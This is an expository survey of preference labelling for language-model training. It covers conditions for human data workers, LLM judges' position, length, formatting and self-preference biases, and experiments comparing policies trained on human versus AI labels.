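Vendors then have workers check one another. Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 workers for a report in The Verge and New York Magazine, which 科技迷M (2026) published in Chinese as *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己*. Some of these workers wrote criteria for a good answer, others graded the criteria, and others used them to judge chatbot answers. If every task gets a review that takes a quarter as long as the task, at the same hourly pay, labour costs rise by 25%. A reviewer who can see the first worker's answer may be tempted to approve it, so the review is worth less than an independent second label.

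### From general workers to specialists

Vendors changed whom they recruited during 2025 and 2026. Mercor took on 30,000 contractors in 2025, and its chief executive, Brendan Foody, says demand from AI companies is three to four times what it can supply. LinkedIn has tested its own marketplace for labelling work, with pay of up to $150 an hour, and Uber has also entered the business. General workers had fewer places to find work, especially after Amazon closed Mechanical Turk.

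Evidence about job losses is patchier. The Daily Dot's *AI firm fires 1,000 contractors* reports that Scale AI dropped over 1,000 contractors by email. The company attributed this to a "shift in business strategy" and didn't say whether specialists would replace them. AI Productivity, a website about AI tools, reports that Mercor replaced a project called Musen, which employed roughly 5,000 people, with one that paid less per hour. Mercor said the new project offered steadier work and more hours. These cases fit a move away from general workers, but they could also have happened because a vendor lost a client or found cheaper labour.

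One reason for the move is that models have caught up with general workers on many tasks. According to Lambert, AI-generated data dominates wherever models are more reliable than people, while people remain essential for the hardest problems and for establishing right answers. That boundary keeps moving, as Dagens PS illustrates with Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician who writes problems for Surge AI. He writes a problem that he believes no model will solve for two years, gives it to the latest version of ChatGPT, and sees the answer half an hour later.

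The work has also changed, from comparing answers to writing rubrics, which are lists of criteria for grading answers to a particular prompt. Lambert gives the example of a museum curator who asks for five obscure artefacts for an exhibition on ancient mysteries. Some of the rubric's ten items are hard rules, such as requiring exactly five artefacts and requiring each to come from a different culture and period. Others are looser principles, such as avoiding unnecessary detail. During training, a language model checks each new answer against the list, and the result becomes the reward.

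Rubrics appeal to developers for tasks such as financial analysis, where a program can't test quality the way it can test whether code runs. Developers can apply a rubric to any number of new analyses, whereas a preference label only records which of two is better.

Rubrics spread the cost of an expert's time over many answers. One worker in Dzieza's report had 3.5 hours for each task, which involved writing a request that a model couldn't handle. At Mercor's average pay, 3.5 hours costs about $390, as much as 39 preference labels at $10 each. If an expert spends that time writing a rubric, and a language model uses it to grade 1,000 answers at $0.01 each, the total cost is about $0.40 per answer. But a mistake in the rubric biases all 1,000 grades in the same direction, whereas a mistake in a preference label affects only one comparison, so it is worth paying a second expert to check the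 rubric.

### What workers report about quality

Workers describe conditions that could easily make labels worse. The fullest survey is *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by AWU-CWA (a union of Google workers) and TechEquity (an advocacy group). It covers 160 data workers in the United States, whose median pay was $15 an hour, half the industry average that Mercor quotes. Among workers who had a target time for each task, more than half felt it was often too short to do the task accurately. Of all respondents, 87% said they were regularly assigned tasks they weren't adequately trained for.

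Time limits can also tighten during a project. The worker with 3.5 hours per task originally had eight, then five. After the cuts, she turned off the vendor's monitoring software and asked chatbots how to change her prompts so that they would fail. She then had another chatbot make the text sound more human, so her client was paying for human expertise but getting work that came partly from chatbots. Mercor told the Wall Street Journal that it had caught contractors using AI to critique AI.

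Chris, a television writer, instead turned the timer off while he read instructions and worked unpaid when he ran over the time limit, because colleagues who admitted to being slow had disappeared from the project. This may have protected the quality of his work, but it also made his recorded times too short. A manager who relied on those records could conclude that the limit was generous and cut it again.

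Much of workers' time is unpaid. In the survey, 66% spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, 26% spent more than eight, and only 30% received pay when no tasks were available. A worker with the median 29 paid hours at $15 who also waits eight hours unpaid earns an average of $11.76 an hour. Workers in five countries told AlgorithmWatch that Outlier mostly didn't pay for training or meetings either (*The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*). Unpaid training gives workers a reason to skim instructions that buyers need them to spend time on. In April 2026, Scale AI agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle claims that included unpaid waiting time, according to bianet.

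Workers also benefit from being fast when work is scarce. 科技迷M says that a worker called Katya and hundreds of others would rush to claim tasks as soon as a manager announced them, watching a progress bar fall to zero. Almost Social's *The Laid-off Scientists and Lawyers Training AI to Steal Their Careers* (2026) quotes another passage of Dzieza's report, in which a worker facing an evening batch wanted to know whether there would be time to sleep. A communications expert interviewed by bianet said that her client cut the time for each task and withheld pay for any that ran over. The project's workforce tripled, and her hours fell from 20 a week to three in her last two weeks.

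Projects can end without warning, which wastes what the workers have learned. Katya's first project stopped two days after she joined. A consultant for the Russian technology company Yandex told bianet that his team of 30 had worked together for two years when they learned by email that their project was over. A buyer who replaces such a team pays again for early batches that are mostly discarded.

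Reports like these can establish that a practice exists and show how it might damage labels, but not how common it is, because workers with complaints are more likely to talk to a journalist or answer a union's survey, and confidentiality agreements keep others silent. None of these workers' accounts included a measurement of accuracy. Shorter time limits may sometimes reduce idle time without doing harm. Vendors could check by comparing accuracy on pairs with known answers before and after shortening a limit, but they haven't published such figures.

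High pay does not guarantee good management. Bitter (2026), in *High pay, chaotic scheduling*, interviewed four people who had trained AI for Uber. They said it paid more than similar jobs they had held, but they complained of long hours, chaotic scheduling and unexplained dismissals.

The evidence about spam is stronger because it comes from a vendor's own documents. Futurism describes internal Scale AI files, obtained by the magazine Inc., about a project called Bulba Experts that was supposed to provide Google with specialists. Between March 2023 and April 2024, contributors submitted large amounts of gibberish, false information and reasoning copied from a chatbot, and Scale AI often still paid them. In a statement quoted in ArnoldIT's *AI Management* (2025), a spokesman said Scale AI had safeguards to remove spam before anything reached customers. Even if those safeguards worked perfectly,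 the spam and the filtering still cost money.

The people who pass a vendor's tests may not be the people who do the work. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in European accounts on platforms such as Outlier. The same trade undermined location checks on Mechanical Turk, and it now occurs on platforms that charge for expertise.

### Whether higher pay buys better labels

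*Financial Incentives and the "Performance of Crowds"* (Mason and Watts, 2009) reports two experiments on Mechanical Turk in which workers who were paid more per task completed more tasks but did no better work. The better-paid workers also thought their work was worth more, so they apparently felt no better rewarded than anyone else. However, workers who had to meet a quota before being paid did better work for less money than workers on an equivalent piece rate.

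Ho, Slivkins and colleagues (2015) found exceptions in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*. They offered Mechanical Turk workers a bonus for good work, on top of basic pay, and quality improved on some tasks. The bonus had to be large enough for workers to notice, but the exact standard required to earn it made little difference. The bonus helped only on tasks where extra effort could produce a better result, such as proofreading, where people who read more slowly usually find more errors.

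Many preference comparisons probably meet this condition. A worker who spends longer comparing two factual answers can check more of the claims in them, so a bonus for accuracy on pairs with known answers might help. The bonus would do little for a comparison of two short poems, and nothing for a proof that the worker can't follow. Withholding pay from workers who exceed a time limit also ties pay to performance, but it rewards speed and discourages them from checking claims.

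In specialist tiers, buyers pay more to hire a different worker, such as a lawyer at $150 an hour, rather than to get more effort from a general worker. The Mechanical Turk experiments varied pay within one pool, so they can't show whether a higher advertised rate attracts better labellers. A vendor could test this by advertising the same job at two rates, screening both groups the same way, and comparing their accuracy on pairs with known answers.

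## How AI labellers perform when tested against people

AI labels cost so much less than human ones that they could be worth using even if they were somewhat worse. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are high in noise and low in bias, and AI labels are the reverse. Recent tests support this for some models but not for others.

### Consistency

Kitch and Shah (2026), in *Learning What Evaluators Value*, compared how consistently people and models review research papers. They used about 27,900 human reviews from ICLR 2024, a machine-learning conference, and about as many reviews of the same papers by each of two models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. Each review included scores from 1 to 4 for presentation, soundness and contribution, and an overall rating from 1 to 10.

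Kitch and Shah looked for the rule that best predicts the overall rating from the three scores, requiring only that a higher score never lowers the predicted rating. They call the average squared error of this rule the irreducible error. Suppose two reviews give 3 for all three scores, but one has an overall rating of 5 and the other 8. Any rule must predict the same rating for both, and the best prediction is 6.5, with a squared error of 2.25 for each review.

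The irreducible error was 0.32 for GPT-4o, 1.14 for Llama and 1.25 for people. The human figure pools many reviewers who weigh the criteria differently, whereas every Llama review came from the same model. Llama was still only slightly more consistent than people, which suggests that AI labels are not always low in noise.

Llama's ratings were also further from human ones. Kitch and Shah compared the rule that best fitted each model's ratings with the one that best fitted people's. The typical gap was about 1 point for GPT-4o and 2.3 points for Llama, so Llama was biased as well as noisy.

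This is only indirect evidence about preference labels. Some of the remaining error may reflect qualities of a paper that the three scores don't capture. A model could also get a perfect result by giving every paper a 6, and GPT-4o did use a narrow range of scores.

### The order of the answers

Showing a judge two identical answers isolates the effect of order, because any preference must come from their position. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, did this with 50 pairs and five models in spring 2025. For each model, the shares of first and second answers chosen differed by at most 0.04.

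But identical answers are an easy test for a judge that is allowed to declare a tie. Consistency is harder when two answers are about equally good but worded differently. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, showed models such pairs in both orders and asked for a single letter. A judge that always chose the same answer regardless of order would pick any given answer in both orders about half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 42% of the time and Llama 3.3 70B 27%, which implies that their choices stayed the same on roughly 84% and 54% of pairs. Llama 3.3 70B was one of the five models that had shown almost no position bias on identical answers.

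The standard remedy for position bias is to run each comparison twice, swapping the order of the answers. Soumik kept the verdict if both runs agreed and otherwise recorded a tie. On 400 pairs from MT-Bench, this raised agreement with people by 4.7 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and by 0.7 to 3 points for the other four models. LLMBar pairs a clearly better answer with one that has superficial appeal. On that set, the method lowered accuracy by 7.5 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 11.1 for GPT-4o.

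The rule for ties probably explains much of this difference. People labelled 24% of the MT-Bench pairs as ties, so a judge that declares more ties will match them more often. LLMBar has no ties, so every tie the judge declares counts as a mistake. Lee and colleagues' method of averaging the judge's probabilities over both orders avoids the problem because it keeps a slight preference for one answer.

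### Length

Soumik tested for length bias by having a model pad 50 answers with filler that added no facts. Each judge's score is the share of pairs where it chose the longer answer minus the share where it chose the shorter one, so a judge that picks the longer answer 70% of the time and the shorter one 30% scores +0.40. The table also shows results for formatting, scored the same way.

| Judge | Preference for longer answers | Preference for markdown | Chose markdown on 30 test pairs |
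|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 | 83% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 | 73% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 | 53% |
| Two people | | | 57% |

With 50 pairs, the margin of error on a length score can be as large as 0.28, so Claude's apparent preference for short answers may be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama prefer long answers by too large a margin for chance to explain.

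Longer answers are sometimes better. When Soumik cut 25 thorough answers to about 40% of their length, each of the five judges preferred the complete version at least 88% of the time.

None of the remedies that Soumik tried reduced length bias in every model. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step before choosing increased its bias, moving its score from −0.04 to +0.26. The best-known correction is length control, which Dubois and colleagues introduced in 2024 for AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark that uses a language model as judge. It fits a statistical model to the judge's choices, with the difference in length as one of the inputs, and predicts what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long. This corrects the average but not the individual labels. It can also remove credit that a longer answer earned by being more complete.

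### Formatting

Formatting had the largest effect in Soumik's tests. Each pair presented the same content in plain prose and in markdown, a simple notation for headings, bullet points and bold type. Soumik showed every pair in both orders so that position couldn't account for the result. Four of the five judges strongly preferred markdown.

People may also find markdown easier to read, so a preference for it isn't necessarily a bias. To check, Soumik and a volunteer each judged 30 of the pairs. They chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while the four AI judges chose it 17 to 40 percentage points more often. GPT-4o was within 3 points of the human average.

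Two people are too few to establish how much readers in general like markdown, especially when one of them designed the test. They agreed with each other on only 53% of pairs. Soumik dropped a third person, who had clicked the first answer every time. The 57% has a margin of error of about 13 points, so Llama's 73% is close to the upper limit, but the two Gemini models and Claude are well above it.

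The preference for markdown also depended on the subject. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude chose markdown in every mathematics pair, but for creative writing Claude had no preference and Gemini 2.5 Pro had only a mild one. Headings and lists may make a worked solution easier to follow, so some of the preference on technical questions could be justified.

Soumik recommends converting both answers to the same format before judging them. Asking for step-by-step reasoning helped less, reducing the score from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude. A prompt that combined reasoning with a scoring rubric and swapped the order of the answers raised Claude's agreement with people on MT-Bench from 58.0% to 69.5%, the largest gain on that benchmark. But Claude's preference for markdown stayed as strong as before, at 0.73, so a developer who tracked only agreement would have missed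 the bias.

### Self-preference

In experiments with news summaries, Panickssery and colleagues (2024) found that leading models could recognise their own text and tended to favour it. According to *Breaking the Mirror* (2025), the models that were better at recognising their text also favoured it more, and fine-tuning could strengthen both. But a strong model may choose its own summary because that summary is better, and summaries have no answer key to check this against.

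Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used mathematics, factual questions and programming tasks, which have checkable answers. Eleven models compared their own answers with those of seven others. On mathematics problems where only one of the two answers was right, Qwen2.5 72B was correct 97% of the time when it chose its own answer. But when its own answer was wrong, it still chose it 86% of the time. Both figures can be high because the model was seldom wrong when the other model was right.

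The 86% figure doesn't prove favouritism either. A model that gets a problem wrong may make the same error when it judges answers to that problem, whoever wrote them. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, controlled for this by replacing the judge's inferior answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question. They counted only the judge's extra support for its own answer as self-preference.

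This control shrank the effect considerably. On AlpacaEval prompts, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own inferior answers an average 39% probability of being better, only 7 points more than it gave other models' inferior answers. When Roytburg and colleagues reran four earlier studies with this control, only about half of the results remained statistically significant. Some bias remained, however. The gap was 23 points for Gemma 2 9B, and in the Qwen2.5 family it rose from 5 points at 7 billion parameters to 12 points at 32 billion.

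Yang and colleagues tested whether 20 newer models favoured their own answers. They had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score every model's answers to 100 prompts, and treated two answers as equally good if their average scores were within a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale. They measured how often each model chose its own answer over an equally good one in both orders of presentation, and subtracted how often it chose one of two answers by other models. LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer 74% of the time, compared with 43% for other models' answers. The figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5 were 19% and 42%, a bias against its own answers. Eight of the 20 models favoured themselves, nine favoured others and three showed little bias.

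These results depend on whether the paired answers were equally good. The two scoring models differed by 0.54 points on average, more than twice the permitted gap. If the scoring models underrated a model's answers, that model would look biased for correctly preferring them. The test also can't show whether a model recognises its own text or favours features common in its answers, such as bullet points.

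Yang and colleagues had models choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the majority choice. This reduced the bias of the most affected models by an average of 31.5%. Evidence is mixed on whether it helps to have models reason before giving a verdict. Chen and colleagues found that it made models less likely to choose their own wrong answers, but Roytburg and colleagues found limited evidence of a benefit after controlling for difficult questions. A developer can avoid direct self-preference by choosing a judge that wrote neither answer, but a judge related to a model that wrote one of them may still favour that model's answer, a problem researchers call preference leakage.

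### Panels of models

Using judges from several companies also reduces self-preference and other biases that the judges don't share, but it can strengthen biases they have in common. If two answers are equally good, the judge that wrote one of them might choose it 74% of the time. Adding two unrelated judges that have no preference and vote independently lowers the majority's rate to 62%, which halves the bias. But if all three judges like markdown and each independently chooses the answer that uses it 85% of the time, the majority chooses it 94% of the time. Soumik cites work by Verga and colleagues in which varied panels were more reliable, and work by Ma and colleagues in which extra judges made some biases worse.

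A panel of models does not always beat its best member, either. Ryu, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone*, had three models compare corrections of ungrammatical sentences. GPT-4.1 mini matched human preferences on 76.0% of pairs, Claude Haiku 4.5 on 80.5% and Grok 4.3 on 75.5%. Their majority vote matched on 79.0% of all pairs, and on 83.1% of the pairs where all three agreed.

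Ryu and colleagues kept only unanimous AI labels for training, then had four people check 50 unanimous pairs and 50 split ones. At least three of the four people agreed on 31 of the unanimous pairs, and the AI label matched their choice on 24 of these (77.4%). At least three agreed on 19 of the split pairs, and the AI majority matched their choice on 11 (57.9%). With so few pairs, the gap of almost 20 points could be due to chance.

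There is better evidence that the judges split on pairs that people also found hard. People reached a consensus on 62% of the pairs on which the judges were unanimous, but on 38% of the split pairs. Discarding split pairs therefore leaves cleaner labels but removes many close comparisons, which may be the most useful for training a reward model. A developer could instead send the split pairs to human experts.

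### Accuracy on pairs with a right answer

Agreement with people can't reveal mistakes that people and models share, so researchers also use pairs with a known right answer. LLMBar is one such collection, and JudgeBench is another that concentrates on difficult cases. On 200 LLMBar pairs, Soumik obtained the following accuracies:

| Judge | Simple prompt | Reasoning step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.5% | 83.5% |
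| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.0% | 83.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.0% | 87.0% |
| GPT-4o | 73.4% | 76.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.5% | 70.5% |

The price rule for tiers assumes that labelling errors are random. Under that rule, raising accuracy from 74% to 87% makes each label worth more than twice as much, so Claude's extra reasoning would justify doubling the price of a label. But LLMBar's wrong answers are designed to look good, so a judge's errors on them are likely to be systematic.

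These are 2025 models, and newer ones may well do better. Chen and colleagues found that models better at solving problems were also better at judging answers to them, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.90 across mathematics, factual questions and programming. An AI labeller is therefore likely to be least reliable on problems it can't solve, where a developer would most like its help.

### How AI labels can get worse

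An AI labeller's accuracy can fall as the policy improves, even without the fatigue and staff turnover that affect human labellers. The policy's answers become more alike, so a fixed bias decides more of the comparisons. Suppose a labeller adds one point on the Bradley–Terry scale for bullet points, and only the worse answer has them. If the better answer is truly two points ahead, the labeller chooses it 73% of the time instead of 88%. If it is only half a point ahead, the labeller chooses it 38% of the time instead of 62%.

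An AI labeller can also change over time. Many developers use a model through a company's servers, where a general name such as "gpt-4o" can point to a different version from one month to the next. Labels collected for one dataset over several months could therefore come from two versions without the developer knowing. Soumik specified a dated version of Claude but used general names for GPT-4o and the Gemini models, and acknowledged that this makes the results harder to reproduce.

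Developers can specify a dated version of the model where the company offers one, and record it with each label. They can also rerun the labeller regularly on a private set of pairs with trusted human labels. This is easier than retesting people, because earlier runs don't affect later ones. As with a crowd-worker pool, comparing agreement on these pairs with agreement on new ones helps show whether the labeller has changed or the pairs have become harder.

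It is important to compare individual labels as well as average agreement. When Soumik changed Claude's prompt, 69 of 400 labels went from not matching people's labels to matching them, and 23 went the other way. Average agreement rose by 11.5 points, a net gain of 46 labels, but 92 labels had changed. A new version could change just as many labels and leave the average the same.

### Deciding whether a model can replace people

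A developer who wants to replace human labellers needs to know how good is good enough. The alternative annotator test, which Calderon and colleagues proposed in 2025, compares the model with each person in turn:

1. At least three people and the model label the same sample of items.
2. The researcher sets one person aside and checks, item by item, whether the model or that person better matches the remaining people.
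3. The researcher repeats this for everyone, using a statistical test to rule out lucky results. The model gets a small allowance because it is cheaper.
4. If the model holds its own against at least half of the people, it passes.

Suppose Ana and Ben prefer answer A, Carla prefers B, and the model prefers A. When the researcher sets Carla aside, the model agrees with Ana and Ben but she doesn't, so the model wins that item. Over many items, the test shows whether the model predicts the group's opinion better than a typical member does.

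It is fairer to compare a model's agreement with people to how often people agree with one another than to a fixed target such as 80%, which people themselves often fail to reach. But if the people are guessing, a model that guesses will match them about as often as they match one another, so researchers should first check that the people agree more than chance would predict. A model can also pass this test because it shares the group's biases. And even if it is as good as one person on each pair, it will repeat the same mistakes across 100,000 labels more consistently than many different people would.

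Agreement with people is a poor measure of an AI judge's accuracy when people make mistakes. If human labels are wrong 17% of the time, even a perfect judge will agree with them on only 83% of pairs. A judge that is right 80% of the time will agree on about 70% if its mistakes are independent of theirs. In both cases, agreement understates the judge's accuracy. But agreement overstates the accuracy of a judge that makes exactly the same mistakes as people, because it will agree with them on every pair while being right on only 83%.

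A developer can use pairs with verified answers for questions of fact, and for questions of taste can aim to match the average of a large group instead of one person's choice. Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, asked language models what percentage of a particular group would find each of 120 online comments toxic. At least 50 people from the group had already judged whether each comment was toxic. When the group was women, one model's estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own judgements.

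This is possible because one person's yes or no is a very rough estimate of a group's opinion. If 60% of a group finds a comment toxic, a single answer has an average squared error of 0.24. A model that is off by 25 percentage points has a squared error of about 0.06, the same as the average of four people's answers. Adding people keeps reducing the error, while asking the same model again changes it little, so a large enough human sample is more accurate than the model.

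Asking a model what share of readers would choose answer A could work the same way for preference labels and would produce a soft label directly. Step-by-step reasoning may not help. Amin and colleagues found that it could make estimates worse, because the models began applying their own definition of toxicity instead of predicting what the group would say. They also expect models to do worse on small or unusual groups, which appear less often in training data.

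## Training experiments with human labels, AI labels and mixtures

A developer wants a good policy, so an AI labeller's accuracy isn't enough to decide whether to use it. Random errors in the labels may largely cancel out during training, while a bias can pass into the policy. The most direct test is to train two policies that differ only in their training labels and have people compare the answers.

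### The first direct comparison

Constitutional AI used human labels for helpfulness and AI labels for harmlessness, so it couldn't show which kind worked better. In 2023, Lee and colleagues compared the two on three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful replies in a conversation, and giving harmless ones. For each task, they took pairs of responses that people had already labelled and had PaLM 2 Large label them again. They trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the AI labels, then used each to train a policy from the same starting model, a much smaller version of PaLM 2.

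With the best prompts, the AI labeller matched the human labels on 78.0% of the summary pairs on which the human labeller had been confident, 69.1% of helpfulness pairs and 72.1% of harmlessness pairs. Reward models trained on AI labels correctly predicted new human labels on 74.2% of summary pairs and 67.8% of helpfulness pairs, compared with 79.3% and 76.0% for those trained on human labels. If agreement with people determined how good the policies were, the human labels should have produced better ones.

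They didn't. Three people ranked the answers to each prompt, with no ties allowed, and the two kinds of label came out about equal:

| Task | Comparison | Win rate | Adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | AI labels against starting model | 71% | 59% |
| Summaries | Human labels against starting model | 73% | 61% |
| Summaries | AI labels against human labels | 50% | 47% |
| Helpful replies | AI labels against starting model | 63% | 61% |
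| Helpful replies | Human labels against starting model | 64% | 61% |
| Helpful replies | AI labels against human labels | 52% | 50% |

The last column adjusts for length. Both trained policies wrote longer summaries than the starting model, averaging 164 characters with AI labels and 161 with human labels, compared with 132. Lee and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts the winner from the ratio of the two answers' lengths, then used it to estimate the win rate for answers of equal length. The adjustment removed more than half of each policy's lead over the starting model on summaries, but barely changed the result for helpful replies.

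A small difference between the two kinds of label could have gone unnoticed. People rated about 2,000 prompts across all the experiments. If 500 of those went to one comparison, a 50% win rate would have a margin of error of about 4 points.

For the harmlessness task, people instead marked each reply as harmful or harmless. They judged 64% of the starting model's replies harmless, compared with 76% for the model trained with human labels and 88% for the model trained with AI labels. This is the only task on which AI labels gave clearly better results, but the measure ignores usefulness, so a model that refused every request would score close to 100%.

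After correcting for length, Lee and colleagues found that neither human nor AI labels meaningfully improved on the starting model on a fourth dataset, Stanford Human Preferences.

### Whether more accurate labels made better policies

Lee and colleagues repeated the summary experiment with a much weaker labeller, a PaLM 2 model the same size as the policy. Its labels matched the human labels on only 62.7% of pairs. On 56% of pairs it chose the same position, first or second, even after the answers were swapped. The resulting policy still beat the starting model 68% of the time. After adjusting for length, the figure was 59%, the same as with the large labeller.

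Averaging over both orders probably explains part of this. When a labeller favours the same position both times, the average is often near 50–50, and the reward model learns very little from such a soft label. Many of the remaining mistakes may have cancelled out. The reward model trained on these labels matched people's choices on 66.4% of held-out pairs, slightly more often than the labeller had on its own test pairs.

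In another test, small differences in label accuracy seemed to matter a lot. Lee and colleagues trained two policies on labels from PaLM 2 Large, one using a simple prompt whose labels agreed with people's 76.1% of the time and the other using a detailed prompt whose labels agreed 78.0% of the time. People preferred the policy from the detailed prompt 59% of the time, or 55% after adjusting for length. Yet the reward model trained on the detailed prompt's labels was less accurate, matching 74.2% of held-out human labels compared with 77.9% for the other.

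It is unclear why a 2-point gap in agreement would matter this much when a 15-point gap hardly did. Results also varied between evaluations. Policies trained with the detailed prompt beat the starting model 71% of the time in the main experiment and 67% in this one. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that comparing two policies can't establish a general rule.

Dropping the reward model had a clearer benefit. In direct RLAIF, the AI labeller scores each new answer during training. With the small labeller, people preferred the resulting summaries to the starting model's 74% of the time (65% after adjusting for length). They also preferred them 60% of the time to summaries from a policy trained through a reward model with a labeller of the same size. A reward model can become less reliable as the policy changes, because it learns from answers that earlier models wrote. The labeller scores each new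 answer directly, but it has to run throughout training.

### A later comparison with GPT-4o

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, set out to combine human and AI labels, but their results also let us compare the two. They used GPT-4o to label Reddit summaries and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness conversations, then trained a small open model, Qwen2.5 3B, directly on the labels with DPO.

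On summaries, the policy trained on GPT-4o's labels beat the starting model 59.2% of the time, and the policy trained on the original human labels beat it 59.4% of the time. On the conversations, the figures were 49.2% and 51.0%, so training on either kind of label made little difference. One possible reason is that DPO used a fixed set of answers by older Anthropic models, whereas Lee and colleagues' policies wrote new answers during training and got scores for them.

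Claude 3.5 Sonnet, not a person, chose the winners in this experiment. This weakens the result because a policy trained on AI labels learns to match AI models' preferences, and an AI judge may then reward it for matching preferences that people don't share. Xu and colleagues used Claude instead of a GPT model to reduce self-preference, but this doesn't remove preferences that Claude and GPT-4o have in common.

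### Learning from a stronger model's answers

A strong model can label a weaker model's answers or write answers for the weaker model to copy. In 2024, Sharma, Keh and colleagues argued in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* that developers had credited AI labels with gains that copying the strong model's answers could have achieved.

Many open models at the time learned first from example answers by GPT-3.5 and then from preference labels by GPT-4, a stronger model. Sharma and colleagues compared this procedure with training only on GPT-4's answers, using the same prompts for both. They tested several open models, including Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek. In the preference-label version, each model learned from GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts and from GPT-4's labels on the other 90%.

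The GPT-4 labels improved most models' win rates by over 10 percentage points compared with training on GPT-3.5's answers alone. But training on GPT-4's answers did as well or better for every model. Adding GPT-4's preference labels brought little or no gain when the example answers came from GPT-4. The same pattern appeared when Claude both wrote the answers and labelled the preferences.

Copying a stronger model's answers can work better than training on preference labels, because the labels only compare the answers available. Suppose a model's answers have quality scores spread evenly between 30 and 50. Picking the better of two raises the average from 40 to about 43. If a stronger model's answers average 80, learning to imitate them could raise the average much more, even if the imitation is poor. Sharma and colleagues found the same effect in a simulation with 100 possible answers.

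The model being trained also limits how much better preference data helps. Sharma and colleagues trained Llama 7B and Mistral 7B, each on preference labels for its own answers, then swapped the two sets of labelled answers. Mistral scored 71.1% with its own set and 68.5% with Llama's. Llama, the weaker model, scored 45.0% with its own set and only 47.6% with Mistral's better one.

Sharma and colleagues used GPT-4, with the same prompt, to label the training pairs and to score the final policies. This should have favoured the policies trained on its labels, so the finding is more convincing because policies trained to copy GPT-4's answers still scored higher. However, GPT-4 may also give higher scores to answers that resemble its own, which would benefit a policy trained to copy it. Human judges could have separated the two effects.

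An experiment by Lee and colleagues suggests that AI labels can do more than make up for weak example answers. In their test of direct RLAIF on helpful replies, the same model served as labeller and starting model, so no stronger model contributed knowledge. People still preferred the trained policy's replies 66% of the time. A model can apparently recognise the better answers among its own and learn to write more of them.

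Sharma and colleagues also caution against applying their conclusion to human labels. Writing a detailed answer is much more work for a person than choosing between two answers. Having a language model choose can cost more than having it write an answer, because it has to read both answers first.

### Preferred answers that contained more mistakes

Li, Xiao and colleagues (2024) report in *HRLAIF* that when they trained a Chinese and English chat model at Tencent using preference labels from GPT-3.5, people preferred the trained model's answers even though more of them failed to do what the user asked. People checked 500 labelled pairs in each main category and found the labels much less accurate for problems with a definite answer than for open questions.

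| Task | Ordinary AI labels correct | Labels correct with an answer key |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 48.1% | 82.2% |
| Mathematics | 55.6% | 80.0% |
| Open questions | 78.1% | 78.1% |
| Reasoning, reading and summaries | 56.6% | 56.6% |

On multiple-choice questions, GPT-3.5 did no better than a coin flip. It tended to choose the more detailed and better-presented answer, even when that answer's final choice was wrong.

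About 20 people then evaluated the trained policy on 240 new prompts, with three votes on each result. They preferred its answers to the starting model's, with a win ratio of 58.1%, but found fewer of its answers satisfactory (140, compared with 151 for the starting model). An answer counted as satisfactory only if it was honest, harmless and helpful.

In one example, the user asked for the final cost of a $25 haircut with a 15% tip. The starting model correctly answered $28.75. The trained policy gave the same answer and showed how to calculate the tip, so people preferred it. In another, the user asked for the next line of a classical Chinese poem. The trained policy added a long, inaccurate commentary on the poem, which made the answer unsatisfactory.

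A drop of 11 satisfactory answers out of 240 could be due to chance. Benchmark scores are stronger evidence that training did some harm. The average over four tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding fell from 47.3 to 39.4 after 360 training steps.

Li and colleagues improved the labels by giving GPT-3.5 the correct answers to the mathematics and multiple-choice problems. GPT-3.5 first checked which responses reached the right answer, and any correct response ranked above any wrong one. If both were correct, it compared their reasoning. If both were wrong, the pair counted as a tie and the reward model didn't train on it.

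The policy trained with the corrected labels gave 156 satisfactory answers and still had a preference win ratio of 56.9%. After 360 steps its average benchmark score was 47.3, the same as before training. The more accurate mathematics labels did not improve its performance on a test of school mathematics, although the policy trained on ordinary AI labels improved somewhat. Li and colleagues suggest that better labels helped keep the model stable in general but did not necessarily improve the skill they covered.

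The experiment included no policy trained on human labels, so it can't show whether using them would have avoided these problems. But it shows that a developer who looks only at win rates can miss a decline in correctness.

### Adding errors on purpose

Researchers can measure the effect of labelling errors by reversing some labels before training. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024) did this for two tasks, with three types of noise.

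| Share of wrong labels | Effect on the policy |
|---|---|
| Below 30% | Each 10-point increase in errors lowered the win rate by less than 10 points |
| Above 40% | A 10-point increase in errors could lower the win rate by 20–30 points |
| 45% | Win rate still above 50%, so training still helped |
| 50% (random labels) | Win rate below 50%, so training made the model worse |

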